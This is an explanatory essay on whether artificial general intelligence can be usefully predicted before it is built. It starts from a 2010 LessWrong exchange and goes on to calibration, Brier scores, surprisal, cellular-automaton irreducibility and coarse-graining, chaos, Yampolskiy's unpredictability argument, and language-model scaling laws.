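# Whether anything useful can be said about artificial general intelligence before it is built

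## The 2010 exchange and the ideas it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual tasks that people can do. For decades, while nobody could build one, engineers, philosophers and forecasters argued in their writing over when AGI would arrive, what goals it would have and whether people could keep it safe. Their arguments depend on whether anyone can know anything useful about an invention before it exists, which is a question for the theory of knowledge as much as for computing.

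Two people argued about this in 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning, probability and the future of AI. The first commenter held that any attempt to predict how a successful AI would turn out is speculative, and gave that statement a probability of 80%. The other replied that the statement was either plainly false or plainly true, depending on what "speculative" meant, and that 80% suited neither case. The claim changed several times over the next few comments. Some later versions are much easier to defend than the original, but they have different consequences for anyone who wants to prepare for AGI.

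### The Irrationality Game

The exchange was part of the Irrationality Game, which members of LessWrong were playing by 3 October 2010. The game's rules explain why the exchange includes a number and why the reply takes the form it does. Players posted beliefs that they thought were more likely to be true than other members would, each with a probability or a phrase such as "fairly confident". Everyone else then reversed the forum's usual voting practice, voting a comment down if they agreed with it and up if they disagreed, so the beliefs that the forum found most irrational scored highest. One player reached the top of the forum's list of best comments by giving a 95% probability to the view that flying saucers are physical objects and the product of a superior science.

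Readers voted on the probability as well as the belief. A reader who thought a statement was 90% likely was supposed to vote up a comment that gave it 99.9%, because the gap is large. A reader who thought it was 99.5% likely could vote either way. Too little confidence was as much a fault as too much. When one player gave only a 60% probability to the claim that some fat-loss methods work better than a placebo, several readers voted the comment up because they thought the claim was close to certain.

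A participant complained that this made the scores hard to interpret. The complaint was fair, since a high score does not show in which direction the readers disagreed. The problem took an unusual form with the AI comment, whose critic thought 80% was too high on one reading of the sentence and too low on the other.

The organiser also asked players to word their beliefs precisely. Readers learn little from "I believe in God", at 99%, until they know which God the player means. Players were to keep preferences out of the game and avoid the word "should", which the organiser thought almost always made a belief imprecise. If a statement was still vague, readers were to vote on their best interpretation.

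The percentage that a player gave is a credence, which is a degree of confidence in a statement, expressed as a probability. The number can be interpreted through betting, where a person with a credence of 80% should think it fair to stake four dollars to win one. It can also be interpreted through a track record, where a person is well calibrated if about 80% of the things they give 80% happen.

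Elsewhere in the game, another player denied that such numbers mean anything when people attach them to common-sense judgements. On this view, people cannot observe how their brains reach a judgement and get only a rough feeling of certainty, so the percentage is a figure of speech. The same player made an exception for a factory worker who removes faulty items from a production line and has long been right 99.7% of the time. The figure of 0.997 is useful for each of the worker's judgements because it is based on a long run of similar ones. Opponents replied that a person's choices between bets reveal a probability even when the person cannot find one by introspection, and that a number conveys more than an adjective does. Whichever side is right in general, the first commenter's 80% has no such record behind it, because nobody has watched a series of AGIs arrive and counted how many of the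 predictions about them came true.

### The claim and the reply

The first commenter packed the whole argument into one sentence. Taken apart, it runs as follows.

1. Many real-world systems that look much simpler than the human brain are already complex in a formal sense.
2. The human brain is perhaps the third most complex thing that people have yet encountered, after the ecosystem, of which it is a part, and the universe, of which the ecosystem is a part.
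3. Predicting what a complex system will do takes more computation than letting the system run and give its own answer.
4. So any attempt to predict the outcome of a successful AI implementation is speculative (80%).

The comment's premises are about brains and simpler systems, but its conclusion is about AI, so the argument relies on an unstated assumption that a successful AI would also be complex in the relevant sense. This assumption is easy to grant, and the first premise supports it, because if complexity begins far below the level of the brain, even an AI much simpler than a brain would be complex.

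The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which resembles an idea from the study of computation called computational irreducibility: for some processes, nobody can find the exact result faster than by running the process. The comment's version is stronger, because prediction would take more work than running the system, and broader, because it covers complex systems in general. Even if both extensions are sound, irreducibility concerns exact results, and few people who ask about AGI want an exact list of everything it will do.

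Two words in the conclusion are also ambiguous. The "outcome" of an AI could mean every sentence it will ever produce, or whether people are better or worse off ten years after someone switches it on. "Speculative" could describe a baseless guess, or any statement about the future that could turn out wrong. Harvest forecasts are speculative in the second sense, but farmers and grain traders still use them.

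The replier began with the second ambiguity. The comment meant either "we can't say anything about AI", which seemed clearly false to the replier, or "an AI will surprise us", which seemed clearly true. Someone who accepts those verdicts should give the first statement a probability well below 80% and the second a probability well above it. The replier could not imagine a statement intermediate enough to deserve the first commenter's 80%.

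The replier gave no examples of things one can say about AI, but other players did. One gave 90% to the view that a single AI in control of everything would not be a stable state of affairs. The player also gave 75% to the view that superhuman intelligence would not bring an insurmountable advantage over humanity as a whole, and 60% to the view that intelligent beings with values radically unlike ours would be much more likely to trade and compromise with people than to attack them. These are definite statements that could be wrong, but they disprove only the most literal form of the claim that nothing can be said. A sceptic can answer that people can say all sorts of things without good grounds. The first commenter gave up the literal claim at once.

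### The retreats

The first commenter accepted the replier's analysis, blamed the wish to be brief, and offered a new version of the claim, which was that people can say things about AI but are a very long way from being able to say anything "particularly worth saying". The commenter compared them to a 19th-century weather forecaster trying to predict the following week's weather, who does well to improve the instruments and the analysis but should expect no useful, practical information for a few lifetimes. The commenter added that they had grown more confident of this with further thought, and that LessWrong's readers had found the claim less contrarian than they had hoped.

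The weather comparison makes a different kind of claim from the opening comment. The opening comment relied on a principle that would still hold after a few lifetimes, that predicting a complex system always takes more computation than running it. The weather comparison implies only a delay, since it assumes that better tools will eventually improve predictions about AI, as they improved weather forecasts. This view doesn't need the argument about computation, which gives no reason to expect the delay to end. It is also far easier to test. A few lifetimes is more than a century, so a single useful and correct prediction about AI within a decade or two would count against it.

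The replier asked whether "speculative" now meant that the matter was generations away, and suggested a restatement. In this version, AI was perhaps so far off on the "tech-tree" that its eventual designers should ignore what current researchers predict. The replier thought this was also substantially overconfident. A technology tree is a chart, familiar from strategy games, that shows which inventions must come before others, such as bronze before iron. An invention is far off in this sense when many of the steps before it are missing, regardless of how many years they may take.

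The restatement moved the dispute from what people can know to what designers should do with it, and these questions can have different answers. A designer might reasonably look at a prediction with a one-in-five chance of being right if ignoring it could be disastrous and checking it takes little effort. Saying that future designers should set aside everything written beforehand is therefore a very strong claim, stronger than saying that most of it will turn out wrong. The restatement also contains the word that the organiser of the game had asked players to avoid.

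The replier also took the distance to be the distance to AI itself, while the first commenter had spoken of the distance to useful knowledge about AI. AGI could arrive before that knowledge does. Its builders would then have little idea of what they were about to switch on, which seems closer to the first commenter's worry than a long wait would be.

The first commenter replied that the point was still not clear and restated it one last time. The commenter argued that AI is by its nature so complex that it will confound and surprise people even if they get better at predicting the kinds of characteristics it might have. In the commenter's view, attempts to develop Friendly AI are interesting and as worthwhile as any other effort to extend understanding, but the people who build AI can rely on them only as "hopeful pointers".

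Around 2010, "Friendly AI" meant an AGI designed so that its goals are good for people, and also the research towards building one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, was its best-known advocate, and many of the forum's readers cared deeply about it. It had also received some notice outside the forum. A player in the same game pointed out that Peter Norvig of Google discussed the friendliness of AI in the third edition of a standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A remark about the limits of prediction had thus become one about the value of work that the audience admired. The first commenter saw this, said that an attempt to be contrarian now risked looking mean, and left the discussion.

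The last version is a weaker claim than its tone suggests. It allows that people may learn to predict the kinds of characteristics an AI will have, which is coarse-grained prediction of a system's large-scale features without the details. Even a hopeful pointer is useful if it leads a builder to look in the right place. That leaves the claim that nobody should trust a design for a safe AGI merely because the theory behind it looked sound before anyone had built one. An engineer could accept the same claim about bridges. The remaining dispute is over how useful the early theory is before testing starts, and whether builders will get the chance to test an AGI and correct it.

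No probability came with this version. The 80% belongs to the opening sentence, which its author had given up one comment later.

### AI in 2010 and in 2026

In 2010 the two of them had little AI to check their views against. Another player in the game doubted that Google was working on AGI yet, because the company was getting so far with statistical methods and clever tricks, and AGI research would take a lot of work for a very uncertain benefit. In February 2011 IBM's Watson, a system built to play the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, beat two of the show's champions. In July 2025 general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. As of December 2026, general-purpose models also do research.

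## What the two claims say and how sure one can be of each

The exchange contains at least three claims besides the replier's two readings of the opening comment, and the two commenters moved from one claim to another without saying so. The table lists these five claims from strongest to weakest. A "statement" here means one made before an AGI exists.

| Claim | Nearest point in the exchange | What would count against it |
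|---|---|---|
| No statement about AGI beats chance | "We can't say anything about AI" | A large set of early statements that does better than guesses by people who know nothing of the subject |
| No statement is useful for any decision | Nobody can yet say anything "particularly worth saying" | One decision that went better because somebody took an early statement into account |
| No builder of an AGI can rely on any statement | "Hopeful pointers" | An early statement that builders used without testing it afresh, and that held for the finished system |
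| Nobody can foresee in detail how an AGI will work | The argument from complexity | A detailed description from before the system existed that matches it |
| Something about AGI will surprise people | "An AI will surprise us" | An AGI with no feature that informed people had thought unlikely |

Some of this evidence is much easier to get than the rest. To refute the claim that statements about AGI are useless, one needs only a single good decision that such a statement helped someone make, for a reason and not by luck. More than one correct prediction is needed to refute the claim that none beats chance, because thousands of people have written about AI and some wild guesses were bound to come true. The claim about builders is harder to test before an AGI exists, since a sceptic can always answer that AGI will differ from earlier systems. It is hard to imagine any evidence against the claim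 that something will surprise people.

Each claim in the table implies the one below it. If no statement beats chance, none can improve a decision, because a planner would do as well by picking statements at random. If no statement can improve a decision, builders can't rely on one, since relying on a statement means using it to make decisions. If builders can't rely on any statement, nobody can foresee the workings in detail, because builders could rely on a well-founded description of them.

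Surprise follows less strictly from this, because it requires an expectation. Nobody can foresee the result of a hundred coin tosses, but no result surprises a person who expected nothing in particular. The exception is if "surprise" covers everything that people failed to name in advance. People who write about AGI usually have definite expectations, so the inference is safe in practice.

The steps don't work in reverse. An engineer can rely on a calculation of how much weight a bridge will bear without foreseeing where each crack will appear. A ship's captain cannot rely on a forecast that gives a 60% chance of a storm, but may well load the cargo a day early because of it. A statement can also be more accurate than chance by so little that no decision depends on it. For example, a better estimate that raises the risk of a trip from 10% to 12% doesn't help someone who would cancel only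 if the risk were above 50%.

This ordering limits how sure a person can be of each claim. A claim can't be more probable than something that follows from it, so a consistent person's credence can't fall from the top of the table to the bottom. To use invented numbers, a person could consistently give 2% to the claim that no statement beats chance, 15% to the claim that no statement is useful, 80% to the claim that builders can rely on none, 95% to the claim that nobody can foresee the details, and 99% to the claim that something will surprise people. The replier could not imagine an intermediate statement that deserved 80%, but the first commenter arrived at one three comments later.

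### How an ambiguous sentence gets 80%

The replier's criticism works better against the opening sentence as it was first worded. Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that "speculative" means that an AI will surprise people, and holds that claim at 99%. The same reader thinks it 20% likely that the word means that nobody can say anything about AI, and holds that at 2%. The reader's credence in the sentence is then

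0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.796,

or about 80%, although the reader is nearly certain about AI on both readings. All of the real doubt is about an English word. A discovery in AI research would barely move the number, while a one-line reply from the sentence's author would move it to 99% or to 2%. That makes a practical test for any middling probability on a loosely worded claim: ask what the speaker meant, and see whether the number jumps.

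This sum can describe a speaker as well as a reader, because people often feel confident of a claim before they have settled what it means. The first commenter agreed that the sentence had not been clear. The 80% may have arisen in this way, or it may have come from honest doubt about the argument, and nobody can tell now. A mathematician who thinks a proof is probably sound, but has not checked every line, can reasonably give its conclusion 80%, even though the conclusion is precise and its truth or falsity is fixed.

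A claim with a date and a criterion shows more directly that the middle is not empty. In October 2010 a player could have written this:

*On 3 October 2020, five people who lead the building of the most capable AI systems of the day will read 50 predictions about the design or behaviour of advanced AI, which the organiser has picked at random from works that appeared before October 2010. For ten of the predictions at most, a majority of the five will say that knowing it helped them, or would have helped them, with a design decision. (80%)*

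The panel could settle this in an afternoon. If ten seems the wrong limit for 80%, the player can change it. A limit of 50 makes the statement certain and a limit of zero makes it much less likely, so raising the limit one prediction at a time will bring the probability close to 80% at some point. For claims about when something will happen, the player can adjust the date in the same way.

The first commenter was concerned with whether early theory is useful to builders, and the precise version of the claim tests this only indirectly, through the panel's opinion. The panel's members might forget where they got an idea, or fail to credit a warning that kept them from trying a bad design. Still, the replier's rule does not hold in general, although it holds for the two readings the replier considered, which are at opposite ends of the table.

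### Calibration and informativeness

The panel's verdict alone could not show whether 80% would have been a good probability for the panel statement. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews the research on calibration, the long-run match between people's probabilities and how often the events happen. A person can give 70% to a statement that proves false without having made a mistake, but giving 70% to each of 10,000 independent statements is certainly a mistake if only 25 prove true.

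A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 300 days out of 1,000, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says "90%" on 250 of the days, and it rains on 225 of them. On the other 750 days, this forecaster says "10%", and it rains on 75. The second forecaster is also calibrated, and is informative as well because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

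The Brier score measures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

- Always saying 30%: 0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.
- Saying 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest: each group of days averages 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, so the total is 0.09.

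The score comes from Brier (1950), at the United States Weather Bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* uses nearly the same example, with rain on three occasions out of ten. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so always saying 30% scores 0.42 in that paper, twice the modern figure. The ten real forecasts in the paper scored 0.19.

Brier wanted a score that would not give forecasters a reason to say something other than what they thought, and this one has that property. A person whose credence is 80% can expect a modern score of 0.16 by saying so. Rounding up to 100% gives a worse expected score of 0.20. Brier also warned that forecasts can match observed frequencies well without being useful. Forecasts near 0% or 100% are generally the most useful, if the forecaster has the skill to justify them.

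Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a way to split the score into three parts, which they take from the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the rainy town. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and how often the event then happens, which is zero for both forecasters. Resolution is the average squared distance between the rate of rain within each group of days and the overall rate of 30%. It is zero for the forecaster with only one group and 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.12 for the other, which accounts for the whole fall from 0.21 to 0.09.

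Statisticians can miss this difference if they check only calibration. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated four weather forecasters over 10,000 rounds. One knew the current state of the atmosphere and used it perfectly. Another ignored it and gave the same forecast every time, based on the long-run climate. The other two distorted their forecasts in ways that cancelled out over many rounds. All four passed the usual calibration check, which is whether the probabilities a forecaster gave to values below the actual outcome are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend forecasts that are as concentrated as possible while remaining calibrated.

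It is easy to be calibrated about AGI in the same empty way. A person who gives each of the twelve months a 1/12 probability of being the month in which somebody first switches on an AGI is certain to be calibrated, because exactly one of the twelve statements will come true. A person can also be calibrated about ambiguous sentences without finding out what they mean. Suppose that, across many sentences like the opening comment, the author meant the claim held at 99% in 80% of cases and the claim held at 2% in the rest. Giving every sentence 80% is almost perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.16. Asking each author which claim they meant, and then answering 99% or 2%, improves the score to about 0.01 without any new knowledge about AI.

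### Measuring surprise

Information theory also provides a measure for the claim that AI will surprise people. The surprisal of an outcome *x* is −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gave it beforehand. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome given a probability of 50% carries 1 bit of surprisal, one given 80% carries 0.32, and one given 1% carries 6.6. Entropy is the average surprisal a forecaster expects, weighting each outcome by its probability, or −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*). *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explains that entropy is high when the probabilities are spread evenly and low when they are concentrated on a few outcomes.

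Anyone who is less than certain therefore expects some surprise. Someone who assigns a probability of 80% to each of a series of statements expects an average of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits of surprise per statement. If only half of the statements prove true, the average is 1.32 bits, which is more than the person expected and a sign of overconfidence. If 95% prove true, the average is 0.42 bits and the person was too cautious.

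Researchers have found the overconfident pattern in people many times. Lichtenstein and colleagues review experiments in which people answered numerical questions with a range they thought had only a 2% chance of missing the true value. In many of these experiments, the ranges missed between 20% and 50% of the true values. In one, 31 people were given past figures for 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index, and estimated a future value for each. Their ranges missed 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value.

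The same comparison works for machines that produce probabilities, such as language models, which assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, count a model as calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its average surprisal on text that people wrote. An overconfident model has too little entropy and repeats itself, while an underconfident one has too much and becomes incoherent. Using 5,000 examples for each measurement, they found that models that had not been further trained to follow instructions had too much entropy, and that the excess grew as the text went on. That training lowered entropy and left the largest models with too little.

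There will be only one first AGI, and the comparison doesn't work with a single outcome. A person who gives 80% to a statement expects an average surprisal of 0.72 bits, but will get either 0.32 or 2.32, so one result will always make them look too cautious or too confident. Somebody who correctly gives a biased coin a 99% chance of heads will look wildly overconfident on one toss in a hundred. Thorarinsdottir (2021) teaches in the lecture *Forecast evaluation I* that one forecast and one observation can't establish whether a forecaster is calibrated. Even with many pairs, the aim is to detect miscalibration, not to prove calibration.

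The objection is right about calibration, but a single outcome can help to choose between two forecasters. If one gave the event a chance of 1 in 1,000, the other gave it 1 in 5, and it happens, the evidence favours the second by 200 to 1. Building one AGI would also show which of many separate statements about its cost, abilities and faults were true. These would not be independent tests, because one mistaken assumption could make dozens of the statements false together.

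### Where the surprise will fall

AGI would surprise even a good forecaster. Suppose someone predicts 100 features of the first AGI, gives each prediction a 90% chance of being right, and is perfectly calibrated. About ten of the predictions will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. "It will surprise us" is therefore almost sure to be true of this forecaster, whose work would be extremely valuable, and equally sure to be true of someone who knows nothing, so the claim does not help to tell the two apart. Learning that a 99% claim has come true provides about 0.01 bits of information.

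The first commenter's last version of the claim went further, saying that AI would "confound" people as well as surprise them. If that means more surprise than people expect, they can consistently believe it about others but not about themselves, because those who think their ranges are too narrow should widen them, and would then no longer expect the extra surprise. The first commenter seems to have had other people in mind, and ended by saying that the core of the matter was the relationship between the inevitable surprise and the attitude of researchers. In that form, the claim is that a particular group is overconfident, and anyone with a list of the group's predictions could check it.

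A warning about surprise is useful to a builder only if the forecaster specifies which expectations are weak, by giving wide ranges for some things and narrow ones for others. A forecaster in 2010 might have said that the first AGI could draw anything from 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, to a gigawatt, but that there was a 95% chance it could converse in ordinary English. A builder who trusted this forecaster would put off choosing a power supply and start planning for users who talk to the machine. If the first AGI then understood no human language, readers could fairly hold the error against the forecaster, who had been confident that it would converse in English.

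## The argument that complex systems cannot be predicted

If the first commenter's opening argument is right, no one can forecast AI, however well calibrated they are. The commenter starts from the complexity of simple systems, says the human brain is far more complex, and then applies a general rule about how much computation prediction takes. The claim about simple systems is sound, but the general rule is too strong, and the conclusion does not follow even from a corrected version.

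### A row of black and white cells

The standard example of a simple system with complicated behaviour is the cellular automaton. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight ways to colour three cells, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who made these systems famous, numbered the rules by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. Two of them look like this, with 1 for black and 0 for white.

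| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New colour under rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Rule 128, a stretch of black cells with white on either side loses one cell at each end at every step until none are left. Rule 146 has only two more 1s in its list, but it produces a speckled pattern that looks random.

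Complexity does begin far below the level of the brain, as the commenter held, but so far below that the brain's place in the ranking adds nothing to the argument. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) report in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that Matthew Cook proved rule 110 is capable of universal computation, which means that it can carry out any calculation a computer can, given the right starting row. An automaton with eight lines of instructions is therefore as hard to predict, in the worst case, as any computer program. The ranking even counts a little against the conclusion, because the universe is at the top of it and astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead.

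### Whether prediction takes more work than waiting

Some automata have shortcuts. If rule 158 starts from a single black cell, working out the thousandth row step by step takes about a million applications of the rule, because each row is two cells longer than the one before. But every row follows a simple repeating pattern, so anyone who knows it can write down all 2,001 cells of the thousandth row directly. Nobody has found such a pattern for rule 30.

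Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that most systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their state after *n* steps is to go through all *n*. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that a program could depart from a cellular automaton's exact path without taking a shortcut, by computing something slightly different from each row and correcting it at the end. They define a process as irreducible if every program that gives the right answer for all *n* must pass through data from which each earlier state can be recovered in much less time than the process takes for an average step. They then prove that no program can be faster than the most efficient step-by-step simulation of such a process by more than a constant factor.

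The theorem supports the commenter's premise only if "more" computation is changed to "no less", and only for irreducible processes. The change matters because a simulation on a faster computer can still predict an event before it happens. Irreducibility is also hard to prove. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye still listed rules 30 and 110 as candidates for a proof, along with functions such as *n*! and the *n*th prime number. The commenter treated a conjecture about most systems as a known property of all complex ones.

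A more basic problem is that irreducibility concerns a different kind of ignorance from the one people had in 2010. It is an obstacle for someone who has the exact rule and starting state and wants the result without running the system. Nobody in 2010 had the code of an AGI, and if they had, they could have run it. They didn't know which system people would eventually build, and a theorem about how much computation a known program takes doesn't show how hard that is to guess.

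### Running and then simplifying

Irreducibility concerns exact states. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether less detailed states are easier to predict. They looked for a way to blur, or "coarse-grain", an automaton so that a simpler automaton would reproduce the blurred picture.

Call the original automaton *A*, the simpler one *B*, and the blurring *C*. The two automata match if, for every starting row *a* and every number of steps *t*,

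*C*(*A*^(*Tt*)(*a*)) = *B*^*t*(*C*(*a*)),

where *T* is the number of steps of *A* that correspond to one step of *B*. In words, running the original and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying the starting row and then running the simple version. The match has to be perfect. If two starting rows look the same after blurring but lead to different blurred futures, the attempt fails.

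Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for matches by grouping the cells into blocks of *N* and computing what *N* steps would do to each block, for every possible colouring of the block and its two neighbours. They then merged some of the block's possible states and checked whether the merged states still followed a definite rule.

Rule 146 passes this test with blocks of three cells. A block counts as black if all three of its cells are black, and as white otherwise. The blocks then follow rule 128, taking one step for every three steps of rule 146. This follows from the table above. Under rule 146, three black cells can stand side by side only where five did one step earlier. Those five require seven one step before that, and the seven require nine. A block is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were all black at the start, which is rule 128 applied to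 blocks. So one can predict that a solid stretch of 300 black cells will be gone within 150 steps, without working out what happens to the cells around it.

The blurring discards a great deal of detail. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld altered a small part of rule 146's starting row. The change spread through the fine pattern without limit, but the blurred picture stayed exactly the same. They also simplified rule 184, a crude model of one-lane traffic, into an automaton whose three states correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

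Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-grained version of 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, including rules of every degree of apparent complexity. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-swapped versions. In 2004 they did not know whether the search had failed on these rules for a deep reason or because it had run out of computing power, but in the longer paper they suspected it was computing power.

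The total of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the simplifications preserve almost no information. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld counted as proven irreducible. They did so because it is universal, which is a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's. They reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell turns white at the first step and stays white. The reduction treats a block of five cells as black if it has the pattern 01010 and as white otherwise. Rule 110 can never produce that pattern, so every block is white after the first step. This prediction about an irreducible system is correct and holds for ever, but it is almost useless, and Israeli and Goldenfeld added the words "however trivial". Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, later wrote that rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable from the right perspective, which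 is more than this result supports.

A better example is a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to one with four colours in which each cell just keeps its colour. The simple version shows where three kinds of lasting structure will remain, but leaves out the more intricate activity among them. This example is also imperfect, because Albert and Culik had left part of the rule open and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the gaps in a convenient way. Still, it shows that a system that can carry out any computation can have large features that are easy to predict.

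Israeli and Goldenfeld's success rate is too high to be luck. With blocks of two cells, which have four possible states, they could reduce about a third of the elementary rules to two-colour automata. When they tried the same with four-colour rules chosen at random, they succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. The blocks do so much better because their behaviour comes from a short rule applied everywhere, which leaves a lot of structure at larger scales. Pessimists often argue that almost all systems one could pick at random are irreducible, but this result weakens that argument because nobody picks physical systems or machines at random.

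The commenter's conclusion depends on the claim that an irreducible system is unpredictable in every respect. Automata are counterexamples to that claim, but they cannot show whether an AGI would have large features as orderly as the black stretches of rule 146.

### Predicting the decisions of something cleverer

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy bases a different argument on intelligence rather than complexity. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can predict a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person.

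1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step of the proof follows from the second only if the person can correctly predict all of the system's decisions, or at least all the hard ones, without help. Predicting easy decisions is not enough, because a beginner at chess can foresee that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen without being able to play like a grandmaster. The person must work without help because an engineer could predict the system's decisions by running a copy of it in a sealed room and reading off its answers, without becoming any cleverer.

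Yampolskiy claims only that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its final goals. He says that better-than-random statistical analysis remains possible, and cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on automata as a practical demonstration of predictability. The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they expected it to play to win. Some writers call this combination Vingean uncertainty.

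Yampolskiy's proof does not establish his conclusion that AI's unpredictability means it can be made safer but never completely safe. Someone can show that all of a system's possible actions lie within certain limits without predicting which one it will take. For example, a programmer who could never guess a chess program's next move can still guarantee that the move will be legal, by having the program choose only from a list of legal moves. The main difficulty is that "safe" is much harder to define than "legal", and nobody can write out the list of safe actions in advance.

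*Unpredictability of AI* also draws on Rice's theorem, which states that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has some particular non-trivial behaviour, such as ever producing a certain output. This threatens useful prediction more seriously than irreducibility does, because a builder would want to know whether a system will ever do a certain thing. But the theorem rules out only a single method that works on every program. Engineers can prove that a particular program never produces a certain output, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. The theorem is therefore a greater obstacle for someone who has to analyse any program they are given than for someone who can choose which program to build.

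### Chaos

A system can also be unpredictable when the calculation is easy. In a chaotic system, small errors in the estimate of the starting state grow so fast that they soon make the forecast useless. Heninger (2023) worked out an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an article for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

The example is an idealised pinball table, on which a ball bounces without losing speed between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 cm. Suppose that nobody can tell which of two parallel paths the ball is on, and that the paths are a tiny distance *d* apart. They meet the curved edge of the disk at slightly different points and so bounce off at slightly different angles. The angle between them is then at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the paths are at least

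(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*

apart. The uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10^−10 m, then after 12 bounces it is 5^12 × 10^−10 m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that seemed to be heading for the centre of a disk may miss it altogether.

Better instruments help very little. Someone who knows the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict only two bounces, and a measurement ten million times finer adds only ten more. Greater intelligence does not help either, because the geometry is already simple enough to do with a ruler and compass. The limit of about 12 bounces therefore applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person.

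AI Impacts also concluded from this that chaos limits how well any intelligence can perform, because nobody can plan a consistently good strategy around events they cannot predict. Yet its article, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, also describes how professionals catch the ball on the flippers, send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and stay away from the disks. When readers discussed the article on LessWrong, several accepted the mathematics but rejected the limit on performance. One pointed out that control can replace prediction. A player who is allowed to touch the ball can guide it between the disks for as long as they like with small corrections, just as fast control systems hold the turbulent plasma in a fusion reactor.

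The objection is a good one. A spectator cannot say where a loose ball will be after 13 bounces, but can say with some confidence that a professional will still be playing in ten minutes, because the player's skill makes the result more predictable than the ball's motion. This helps a forecaster only if the forecaster knows what the player is trying to achieve. Using an AI's skill to predict what it will do likewise requires knowing its goals.

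Chaos in the parts of a system may also have little effect on the whole. Sornette and Osorio give the example of the air in an office. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule past its first few collisions, but the pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of the air closely follow the gas law *pV* = *nRT*, where *n* is the amount of gas and *R* is a constant. Anyone who knows the amount, volume and temperature can therefore calculate the pressure without tracking the molecules.

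### A test on real AI systems

Language models are a way to test this argument on AI itself. Training a model involves a huge number of small adjustments to billions of internal numbers, and nobody knows how to work out the final values without doing the training. If the commenter's rule held for everything about such a system, its developers could learn nothing about a large model before paying to train it.

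Developers can make good predictions of a large language model's loss before they train it. Loss is the model's average surprisal on text, so a lower loss means that the model predicts text better. Researchers found that loss falls along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as they increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power used for training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces the finding back to Hestness and colleagues (2017), and the best-known versions are by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to estimate roughly what loss a much larger model will achieve. This prediction is coarse-grained in the same sense as the one for rule 146, because it gets one large feature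 of the model right but leaves out nearly everything else.

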